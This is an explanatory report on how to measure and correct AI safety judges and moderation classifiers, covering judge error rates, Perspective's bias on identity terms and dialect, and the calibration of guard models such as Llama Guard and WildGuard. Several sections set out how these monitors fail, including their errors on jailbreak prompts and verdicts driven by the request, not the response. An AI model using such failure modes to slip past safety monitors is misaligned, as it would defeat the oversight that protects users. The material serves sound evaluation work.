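The judge wrongly flagged about one harmless response in eight, although Said and Sani read the 3.7% as a sign that it is rarely too strict. The one-in-eight rate is similar to that of the judge in *SARSteer*, but its interval runs from 7% to 22% because there were so few harmless responses. At 1% prevalence, the recomputed rates give a predicted precision of 6%, compared with 20% from the published rates.

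The judge also reported its confidence, which averaged 0.99. Said and Sani take this as a sign that it was applying their criteria well, but only 86.7% of its verdicts in the sample matched the human labels, so it was overconfident by about 12 percentage points. If the sample is typical, the wrong verdicts must have had high confidence too, since they would have to average about 0.92 even if every correct verdict had a confidence of 1. The paper's figures don't show whether the wrong verdicts had lower confidence than the correct ones.

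### Cohen's kappa

Both papers summarise agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the 500-response check, the judge labelled 45.2% of responses unsafe and the annotators labelled 37.2% unsafe. Two labellers who assigned labels at random at those rates would agree on 0.452 × 0.372 + 0.548 × 0.628 = 51.2% of responses. The judge and the annotators agreed on 90.8%, so Cohen's κ = (0.908 − 0.512)/(1 − 0.512) = 0.81. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

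The kappa of 0.692 that Said and Sani report as agreement between their two experts is probably agreement between the judge and the human labels. The table rebuilt with 167 true detections gives that value for judge–human agreement, and the other possible counts do not. If so, the paper gives no measure of how often the experts agreed with each other.

Kappa depends on how common unsafe responses are. If the *SARSteer* judge kept its recall and false-positive rate but only 1% of responses were unsafe, its kappa would fall from 0.81 to 0.11. A high kappa on a balanced sample is therefore weak evidence of how well the same judge would agree with people on ordinary traffic.

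### Correcting the judge's reported rate

A labelled sample can also correct the share of responses that a judge reports as unsafe. Let π be the true share, R the judge's recall and F its false-positive rate. The judge flags a share R of the unsafe responses and a share F of the rest, so it reports

p = πR + (1 − π)F

Subtracting F from both sides gives p − F = π(R − F), and therefore

π = (p − F) / (R − F)

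This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For Said and Sani's judge, p is 0.648, R is 167/193 = 0.865 and F is 10/77 = 0.130. The corrected share of unsafe responses is 0.518/0.735, or 70.4%, so the judge's figure was too low, as Said and Sani suspected. With the same error rates, its figure would be too high if fewer than about half of the responses were unsafe, because false detections would then outnumber misses.

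The corrected figure is uncertain because R and F also come from a sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that allows for this. With n verdicts from the judge, m₁ labelled unsafe responses and m₀ labelled safe ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + π²R(1 − R)/m₁ + (1 − π)²F(1 − F)/m₀] / (R − F)²

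To make the interval reliable in small samples, they first add 1 to each of the four counts in the labelled table, and 1.92 to both the flagged and the unflagged totals. Here that gives R = 168/195 = 0.862, F = 11/79 = 0.139 and π = 0.704. The three terms in the brackets are 0.00016, 0.00030 and 0.00013. Dividing their sum by (R − F)² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.034, so the 95% interval is 70.4% ± 6.6 points, or 64% to 77%. (The full method also moves the centre by 2 × 1.96² × [πR(1 − R)/m₁ − (1 − π)F(1 − F)/m₀], which is negligible here. It assumes that the labelled responses are separate from the ones the judge counts, so the result is approximate in this case.)

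Lee and colleagues tested the method in 10,000 simulated evaluations, each with 1,000 verdicts and 200 human labels. Their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals calculated from the judge's verdicts alone almost never did.

Even with the correction, a judge isn't always worth using. The 270 human labels alone give an unsafe share of 71.5%, with an interval of 66% to 77%, which is narrower than the corrected one. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for 56 pairs of models, with one model in each pair judging the other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Only six pairs needed fewer human labels for correcting the judge than for checking answers directly, even under ideal conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet correcting its verdicts would take about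 four times as many labels as a direct check. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate.

### Prediction-powered inference

The human labels and the judge's verdicts can be combined more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference starts with the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for luck in the choice of sample:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate elsewhere − judge's rate in sample)

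Said and Sani's judge flagged 65.6% of the labelled sample and 64.6% of the other 1,170 responses. The sample therefore probably had a slightly higher share of unsafe responses than the rest, so the estimate should be a little below the human figure of 71.5%. The weight λ sets how much the judge's results affect the estimate, and at 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. PPI++ uses the λ that minimises the estimate's variance, here 0.54, which gives 71.0%.

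| Method | Estimated share unsafe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's 1,440 verdicts alone | 64.8% | 62% to 67% |
| 270 human labels alone | 71.5% | 66% to 77% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 70.4% | 64% to 77% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 71.0% | 67% to 75% |

The judge's verdicts alone give the narrowest interval, but the other three estimates all lie above it.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, built prediction-powered inference into evalstats, an open-source package that applies it to averages and to nine standard statistical tests. Arawjo also gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

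effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

n is the number of human labels, N is the total number of items, and ρ is the correlation between judge and human labels. With ρ² = 0.49, as in the rebuilt table, 270 human labels combined with the judge's labels give about the same precision as 450 human labels alone. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using if it is below 0.2. The package doesn't report corrected statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system or condition compared.

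Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled items to be a random sample of the data in question. The developer also can't use them to improve the judge's prompt, since the judge would then look better on those items than on the rest. Lee and colleagues show that when the labelled set has a different prevalence from the data, prediction-powered inference becomes biased, while Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased as long as R and F are the same in both. A team that has only an old labelled benchmark would therefore need Rogan–Gladen. If it can label a random sample of the new data, prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice.

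### When the correction fails

Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four language models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, and used an AI judge to decide whether each item existed in the catalogue. Of the 201 human labels used to check the judge, 43 were for films, and only three of those films were missing from the catalogue. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gave negative rates of missing films for three of the four models.

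Ravikumar attributes the negative results to having only three labels for films that don't exist. Three is too few: the judge was right about all of them, but the interval for its success rate on such films still runs from 44% to 100%. The paper's error counts point to another cause as well. The judge wrongly rejected one of the 40 films that did exist, which makes F equal to 2.5%, and the formula gives a negative answer whenever the reported rate is below F. The judge had reported rates of 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7% for the four models, so that one error made the corrected rate negative for three of them and the correction useless.

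*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments from different reviewers were similar. It sets such negative estimates to zero, which avoids an impossible number but does not reduce the uncertainty. The formula also cannot give a useful estimate when a judge flags nothing, as happened on one dataset in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions.

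Moderation has the same problem when harm is rare. At 1% prevalence, the *SARSteer* judge would flag about 14.5% of responses. The 314 safe responses in the check put the false positive rate F between 10% and 18%, which gives a corrected prevalence anywhere from about 5% down to −4%. An analyst using these labels therefore can't tell whether the traffic contains no harm or several times the true amount.

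The correction also assumes that R and F are the same wherever the team applies it. The *SARSteer* judge breaks this assumption. On a spoken version of AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, it flagged only three responses (0.58%) from one defended model. With a false-positive rate of 13.7%, it would have flagged about 70 even if every response were safe. Its errors depend on how often a model refuses and then keeps talking, so a single rate for all models and datasets is misleading.

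Correcting for an AI judge's errors is especially risky when comparing models, because the judge's error rates can differ between them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark biology answers from two models. For one judge, R − F was 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's. Correcting both models' results with error rates measured on only one of them can put the models in the wrong order, and in one of Fiedler's comparisons it did so with apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before using the same correction for both.

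Said and Sani suspected that their Gemini judge might favour Gemini 3 Pro, so they had GPT-4o judge 150 of the responses again. The two judges gave Claude the same safety rate, but the Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% safe. If the 150 responses were split equally among the three models, that gap is four responses out of 50, too few to establish favouritism.

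### High agreement does not certify a judge

Arawjo gives an example of a judge that agrees fairly well with humans but still produces a false finding. Six language models graded 860 essays on four topics by students learning English, and the judge's score was the average of their grades. On 30 essays per topic, the judge agreed with human raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, a level researchers often call "substantial". (Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement.) A standard test on the judge's scores showed a significant difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.0002). The human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47).

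The judge had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06. Such errors barely affect kappa, but with hundreds of essays they are large enough to look like a real difference. After prediction-powered correction, the p-value was 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis 300 times, each time randomly choosing which essays to use for human scoring, and the corrected test found a difference in 5% of the runs, about the rate expected from chance.

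In Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa reduced the risk of such false findings but did not remove it. One judge with a kappa of 0.81, the same as in *SARSteer*, still led to a false finding about 37% of the time. With ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was greatest at a weighted kappa of 0.80 to 0.90, probably because even a small consistent bias is easy to detect when a judge has little random error.

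The same thing could happen when a company compares the safety of two chatbots. Suppose 5% of each chatbot's answers are harmful and the judge catches 98% of those. One chatbot tends to explain its refusals, and the judge wrongly flags 14% of its harmless answers. The other refuses curtly, and the judge wrongly flags 1%. The judge would report harm rates of 18% and 6% for two equally safe chatbots. Collecting more verdicts would make this false difference look more certain.

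A judge that agrees with humans on every item in a small sample may still make errors on other items. If they agree on all 30 labelled items, prediction-powered inference treats the judge as flawless. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items for each condition, one false detection and one miss, and disclosing them.

### Errors in the human labels

All these calculations treat the human label as the truth, but Choi and colleagues show that human errors bias a measured rate just as a judge's errors do. Suppose that 1% of items are harmful, and that reviewers recognise 95% of those but also mark 2% of harmless items as harmful. They will report a prevalence of 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the items they call harmful will be harmless. A perfect classifier would appear to have a recall of only 32% when measured against their labels.

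A team that knows its reviewers' error rates can correct for them with the Rogan–Gladen formula. To estimate those rates, it needs several independent labels per item or a set of items with answers settled by experts. Kappa between two reviewers helps detect unclear rules or careless work, but reviewers who share a misunderstanding will agree on wrong labels.

Reviewers who see the AI judge's verdict first may also drift towards it, which would make the classifier look better than it is. Ravikumar's labelling form showed the verdict, so Ravikumar had 59 items labelled again with it hidden, and 56 of the labels stayed the same. But the second form also showed a partly different list of possible catalogue matches, and all three changes involved entries that differed between the forms. Ravikumar calculated that the test had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect, so it doesn't rule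 out an influence. Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the verdict from the start.

If the system under test selects what reviewers see, their labels can miss its errors even when its verdicts are hidden. In an earlier round, Ravikumar used a text-matching program to choose the catalogue entries shown to the annotator, and then tested that program. Whenever the program failed to find a matching entry, the annotator didn't see the entry and couldn't record a miss. The program's measured recall was 1.0 on the catalogue where it made the most errors. Ravikumar discarded those labels and built a separate search to choose the entries.

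## Perspective's toxicity scores for comments that mention identity groups

Perspective is a free service that scores comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw will close the service after 31 December 2026 and offers no help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective is still worth studying because its early versions gave high scores to harmless comments that merely named a group, and the methods developed to measure this fault apply to any safety classifier.

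Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service's documentation, quoted in a question on GitHub, describes the score as the probability that a reader would perceive the comment that way, so a comment can score 0.9 without being severely toxic.

Jigsaw normalised Perspective's toxicity score on a set of comments that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Even if the score were perfectly calibrated on that set, only about 44% of comments scored at 0.9 would be toxic on a forum where 8% of all comments are toxic.

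### Why "I am a gay man" scored high

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw traced the bias to the training data. They used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Early classifiers trained on this data gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

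The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, about 640 training comments contained the word, and nearly 60% of those were toxic. A classifier could reduce its training errors by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity, and it had fewer than 300 harmless examples to correct that association. By contrast, "white" appeared in 0.9% of toxic comments and 0.7% of all comments, so the word alone was a weak sign of toxicity.

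To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates and filled them with about 50 identity terms, producing 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. The labels are beyond reasonable dispute, since "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is harmless whichever term goes in, and "I hate all [term]" is toxic. Two sentences from one template differ only in the identity term, so the term must cause any difference in score.

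The team then chose 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to supply harmless uses of the over-represented terms, and added them to the training data. The variation in false-positive rates between terms fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages did not reduce it. AUROC on ordinary comments was 0.960 before the repair and 0.959 after it, so a tester who checked only AUROC would have missed both the fault and the improvement.

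### Three AUROCs for each group

Calculating the AUROC separately for each group doesn't show whether one group's comments tend to score higher than another's. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with invented scores for comments containing "tall", "average" or "short". The scores separate toxic from harmless comments equally well within each group, with an AUROC of 0.93, but "short" comments tend to score higher than the others. Pooling the three groups lowers the AUROC to 0.79, because harmless "short" comments outscore many toxic comments from the other groups.

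Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore split the test data into four parts, according to whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions the group. They calculate three AUROCs, each from two of the four parts:

| Measure | Toxic comments from | Harmless comments from | A low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
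| Subgroup AUROC | The group | The group | The scores can't separate toxic from harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUROC | Everywhere else | The group | Harmless comments about the group score too high |
| BNSP AUROC | The group | Everywhere else | Toxic comments about the group score too low |

(BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where positive means toxic and the background is every comment that doesn't mention the group. BNSP is the reverse.)

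On the template sentences, Perspective's first toxicity model had a subgroup AUROC of 0.98 for "homosexual" but a BPSN AUROC of only 0.43, meaning that a harmless sentence with that word scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group more than half the time. In a later version, trained with Dixon's repair, the BPSN AUROC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

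### A small fault in the average, a large one for the group

Here is a made-up forum with 10,000 comments, of which 100 mention a particular group.

| Comments | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no mention of the group | 9,100 | 0.10 |
| Toxic, no mention of the group | 400 | 0.70 |
| Toxic, no mention of the group | 400 | 0.90 |
| Harmless, mentions the group | 80 | 0.80 |
| Toxic, mentions the group | 20 | 0.95 |

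The overall AUROC rests on 820 × 9,180 = 7,527,600 pairs, which fall into four kinds:

| Toxic comment from | Harmless comment from | Pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere else | Everywhere else | 7,280,000 | 1.00 |
| The group | Everywhere else (BNSP) | 182,000 | 1.00 |
| The group | The group (subgroup) | 1,600 | 1.00 |
| Everywhere else | The group (BPSN) | 64,000 | 0.50 |

Only the last kind of pair contains errors. Half of these pairs are in the wrong order because the non-toxic comment scores 0.80 and the toxic one scores 0.70. These 32,000 errors are 0.4% of all pairs, so the overall AUROC is 0.996 even though the BPSN AUROC is no better than chance.

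At a threshold of 0.70, the classifier catches every toxic comment and wrongly flags 80 of the 9,180 harmless ones. That is a false-positive rate of 0.9%, which would meet a 1% limit. But those 80 are all of the harmless comments that mention the group. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would avoid these false positives but miss 400 toxic comments. Among the 900 comments flagged at 0.70, the scores barely separate toxic comments from harmless ones (AUROC 0.51), so they don't help reviewers find the mistakes.

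A subgroup AUROC of 1 means that, among comments that mention the group, every toxic comment scores higher than every non-toxic one. The scores are all too high, so a higher threshold for these comments would fix this example. If the subgroup AUROC were 0.5, changing the threshold would not help.

### Dialect

A comment can also score too high because of its author's dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) compared phrases in African American English with equivalents in general American English. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and the African American English version, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95%, though speakers of the dialect understand it as harmless.

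To measure error rates, Sap and colleagues trained their own classifiers on two collections of labelled tweets and used a word-based model to infer each tweet's dialect. Their false-positive rates therefore describe these classifiers, not Perspective.

| Training data and label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| 24,783 tweets, wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
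| 99,996 tweets, wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was still more accurate on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. This is probably because the annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive, so a classifier that flagged nearly all of them would usually match the label.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on millions of other tweets. The one trained on the first collection gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for White-aligned English. The gap was smaller, at 20.0% against 13.5%, when they used Twitter users' self-reported race instead of inferred dialect. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so reading the gaps as bias requires the paper's stated assumption that neither dialect is inherently more toxic on average.

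Perspective's scores correlated with African American English at 0.31 to 0.45 in the two labelled collections, but at only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets. The labelled collections contain far more abuse and profanity than ordinary traffic, so the lower figure may better reflect the average effect on a platform. Perspective can still make large errors on particular phrases even when the average correlation is near zero.

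### Were the scores or the labels at fault?

The scores for the template sentences were clearly wrong, because nobody would label "I am a gay man" toxic. Wrong scores are harder to identify when the comments differ in dialect, because the human labels may be biased too. Sap and colleagues suspected that they were, and tested this by asking crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its inferred dialect, and a third saw the likely race of its author. Workers judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings when they had no extra information, 33.1% when they saw the dialect and 30.1% when they saw the race.

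If some of the original labels were wrong, the false-positive rates in the table are probably too low. Suppose 60 tweets are harmless, but annotators labelled 20 of them offensive. A classifier flags all 20 of these and 18 of the other 40. Measured against the labels, its false-positive rate is 18/40, or 45%. The true rate is higher, at 38/60, or 63%, because the 20 mislabelled tweets are also false detections.

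The experiment shows that the label depends on what the rater knows about the author. It doesn't prove that the lower ratings were correct. About three-quarters of the workers were White, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. According to a summary on Perspective API's website, Jigsaw's later research found that the rater's own identity also affects ratings of comments about identity.

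Perspective's score predicts how readers will react to a comment, so a high score is correct if most readers outside a community would find a greeting rude. The flag is still a false detection for a platform whose policy allows the greeting. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while its instructions to raters required only one of the two. Jigsaw never documented who the raters were, so outsiders can measure the dialect gap but can't establish how much of it came from the labels.

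### Newer moderation services and guard models

Other moderation services share this problem. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial services, including those of OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too much harmless content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people and too many replies that opposed hate speech, but missed hateful comments that avoided explicit terms. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

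Several other studies compare flag rates, which are weaker evidence. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) found that the gaps in flag rates between groups across four services were largest for sexual orientation. But the comments they tested came from a dataset that Borkan and colleagues released. In that dataset, 28% of comments about gay or lesbian people are toxic, compared with 23% of those about heterosexual people, so even a perfect classifier would flag comments about the two groups at different rates.

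The same difficulty affects the largest gaps that *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports for guard models. The study tested sentences from the web that at least one of four older filters had already flagged.

| Guard model | Flagged, cisgender mentions | Flagged, transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
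| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Llama Guard 3 also flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans. However, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary matched 99.3% of those sentences, so the model may have been reacting to sexual content rather than to the group's name. The same blocklist matched 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Swapping the identity term within each sentence would show whether the model was reacting to the term or to the sexual content.

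Two annotators said they would keep 91.3% of the guard-flagged sentences in a sample of 500. This is not the guards' false detection rate, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately over-sampled sentences on which the filters and guards disagreed. They also asked whether to remove each sentence from training data, not whether it broke a guard's policy. The annotators favoured keeping an advertisement for call girls, for example.

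*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared four moderation systems and four general language models with labels from the communities concerned. The 300 test posts each contained one of three slurs that members of the targeted groups sometimes use among themselves with pride or affection. No system reliably matched the community's judgement, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Explaining the difference between reclaimed and derogatory use in the prompt changed the models' reasons more than their verdicts. However, the annotators judged each post as if its author belonged to the group, which a classifier can't determine from the text alone.

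The survey *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) cites an audit in which several language models rated sentences as more toxic in African American English than sentences with the same content in standard American English. Because the content was the same, this result is easier to interpret than a gap in flag rates.

### Why a random spot check misses the fault

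In Dixon's data, harmless comments containing "gay" made up about 0.2% of the total, so a random sample of 500 would include about one. Collecting 50 would take roughly 24,000 random comments for "gay" and more than 300,000 for "transgender".

Sampling only flagged comments helps, but the sample often includes too few that mention a given group. Suppose that 2% of the comments a classifier flags mention the group, and three-quarters of those flags are wrong. A random sample of twenty flagged comments would have a 67% chance of including none that mention the group, and a sample of 200 would include only about four. If the reviewer instead samples twenty flagged comments that mention the group, about fifteen will be false detections, which is enough to establish a serious problem.

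A keyword search is the simplest way to find comments that refer to an identity group, but it misses phrases like "same-sex marriage". Borkan and colleagues had people label which identities each of 450,000 comments referred to. A tester who checks many groups also has to allow for chance. With 50 groups and a 5% significance level, two or three would appear to have a problem even if none did.

Template sentences need no sampling and almost no labelling, so a tester can rerun them whenever the provider changes the model. Providers don't always announce such changes. After one unannounced update to Perspective, the number of prompts it labelled toxic in a widely used benchmark fell by 49%.

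Template sentences can miss faults that appear in real comments. Perspective's first model had a BPSN AUROC of 0.99 for "black" on the templates, but in real comments, Black people were among the groups for which it most often scored harmless mentions too high. Dixon's repair added no harmless examples for "black", and the later model did no better than the first on short comments about Black people.

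## Nine guard models tested for calibration on twelve benchmarks

Outsiders can see only Perspective's final scores, but a tester can read the logits behind every verdict of an open-weight guard model. Liu and colleagues did this for nine guards on twelve public benchmarks, in a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

### From two logits to a confidence

The guards date from December 2023 to mid-2024. According to the conference slides by Liu and colleagues, three are from Meta (Llama Guard 1, 2 and 3), two from NVIDIA (Aegis-Guard Defensive and Permissive), one from the Allen Institute for AI (WildGuard) and one from Shanghai AI Lab (MD-Judge). The other two come from HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on chatbots. MD-Judge and the HarmBench classifiers classify only responses, while the other six also classify prompts.

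In the formula that Liu and colleagues used to turn a guard's two label logits into a probability, only the gap between the logits matters. If "unsafe" has a logit of 12 and "safe" has 9, the gap is 3 and

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−3)) = 0.953

Confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, so logits of 4 and 1 give the same confidence as any other pair 3 apart, about 95%. A gap of 2.2 gives 90%, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. Liu and colleagues sorted the verdicts into 15 equal bands by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE).

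### Most verdicts carried at least 90% confidence

On prompts from WildGuardMix, a test set of 1,725 items, most verdicts from Llama Guard 1, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had 90% to 100% confidence, and too many were wrong for that level of confidence. The Aegis guards and MD-Judge were not generally overconfident. Every guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) was above 10%, which Liu and colleagues regard as poor.

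| Guard | Average ECE, prompts | Average ECE, responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 28.5% | 22.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 23.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 24.0% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7% | 26.1% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0% | 19.4% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.8% |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | 28.0% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | 17.8% |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4% |

WildGuard's first place for prompts depends on the choice of benchmarks. Two of the seven benchmarks in that average contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything with full confidence would have an ECE of zero on them. On the other five, WildGuard's average ECE is 18.1%, and Aegis-Guard Permissive has the lowest, at 15.5%. WildGuard's ECE ranges from 4.4% on one of the all-harmful sets to 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

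The guards did worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. On a HarmBench set of these, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% with an ECE of 34.9%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are.) Liu and colleagues take the high ECE as a reason to doubt the guard's reliability in deployment, but most of it comes from underconfidence. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. At least 21.5 of the 34.9 points therefore come from confidence bands where the guard was right more often than its confidence implied.

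Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the response. HarmBench-Mistral had an ECE of 3.0% on responses from Qwen and 30.1% on those from Solar. These groups have only 62 and 45 responses, and chance alone raises the ECE of a small sample. A perfectly calibrated guard that judged 45 responses, nine each at confidences of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, would still have a measured ECE of about 10% on average. The gap between Qwen and Solar is probably too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller differences between chatbots could be due to chance.

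### High scores that come from the request

To find out what drives the scores, Liu and colleagues replaced each chatbot response with a single space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 still gave these empty responses an average "unsafe" probability of 37% when the user's request was safe and 84% when the request was unsafe. Its score mostly reflected the request rather than the response it was supposed to judge.

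*Safety Reconstructed* found the same fault in newer guards. It paired 250 safe responses first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. Switching to the unsafe prompt raised the share of responses flagged by 31 percentage points for WildGuard and 42 for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The share hardly changed for two guards that use separate instructions for prompts and responses. This fault could produce false detections with high scores, for instance when a chatbot politely refuses a dangerous request, and rescaling the scores would not remove them.

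### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the gap between the logits by a number T, the temperature:

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T))

A temperature (T) above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves scores towards 0 or 1. The tester uses labelled items to find the value of T that gives the correct labels the highest overall probability.

Here are four flagged items, two of them false detections, before and after scaling with T = 3.

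| Item | Verdict | Gap | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | True detection | 6.0 | 0.998 | 0.881 |
| B | False detection | 4.5 | 0.989 | 0.818 |
| C | True detection | 3.0 | 0.953 | 0.731 |
| D | False detection | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.622 |

Half of the flags are correct, so the drop in mean score from 0.94 to 0.76 makes the guard less overconfident. But no temperature can change the order of the scores, which is still A, B, C, D. Item B is still scored as more harmful than item C. A true detection outscores a false one in three of the four pairs, as before, so the AUROC stays at 0.75.

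All four items stay above 0.5 at any temperature. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) show in *Guarding the Meaning* that this holds because dividing a positive gap by a positive number leaves it positive. An operator who uses a threshold other than 0.5 has to convert it. For example, a threshold of 0.90 flags A, B and C before scaling but nothing afterwards, and the equivalent threshold after scaling is 0.675.

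Temperature scaling can't move a flagged item's score below 0.5, so it can't calibrate a guard whose flags are mostly wrong. If only 8% of flags are correct, the scores of flagged items should average 0.08. Platt scaling can move them that low because it adds a constant to the rescaled gap. It keeps the items in the same order as long as the fitted slope is positive, as it was for all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). Isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, can create ties but can't reverse the order of two items. Bista and colleagues point out that neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression guarantees a false-positive rate at any particular threshold.

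### The labels used to fit the temperature

Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to the other benchmarks, which helped only a little. They then tried 100 labelled items from the training data of WildGuardMix, the benchmark they wanted to calibrate for.

| ECE on WildGuardMix | No scaling | T from XSTest | T from 100 similar items |
|---|---|---|---|
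| Llama Guard 1, prompts | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama Guard 1, responses | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

A hundred labels from the right source improved calibration more than 450 labels from a different source. The temperature from XSTest made calibration worse for Llama Guard 3's responses.

Other papers report larger gains. Hu cut the ECE of general language models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, and Na reduced ResponseGuard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. The guards that Liu and colleagues tested had different errors on different benchmarks, so a single number can't correct them all.

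### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The tester gives the guard an input without content, such as a single space, and treats the resulting score as the guard's built-in bias. The method divides each label's probability by that label's probability for the blank input, then normalises the two results.

WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 0.5% probability of being unsafe. If it gives a real prompt 1%, dividing the real prompt's probabilities by the blank's gives 0.01/0.005 = 2 for "unsafe" and 0.99/0.995 = 0.995 for "safe", which normalise to 67% and 33%. The guard now flags a prompt that it had scored as 99% safe. The method effectively moves the threshold from 0.5 to the blank prompt's score. It keeps the order of the items, as temperature scaling does, but changes which ones the guard flags.

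A threshold of 0.005 did more harm than good for WildGuard. It lowered the model's expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.2% or less on the two all-harmful benchmarks, where flagging everything is correct, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's dataset.

Liu and colleagues also tried batch calibration, which uses the average score over a batch of unlabelled items instead of the blank. The table shows the average ECE for each task over all the guards that can be tested on it.

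| Repair | Data needed | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.1% | 21.3% |
| Temperature scaling | Labelled items | 20.5% | 19.8% |
| Contextual calibration | One blank input | 21.5% | 26.4% |
| Batch calibration | Unlabelled items | 25.7% | 21.4% |

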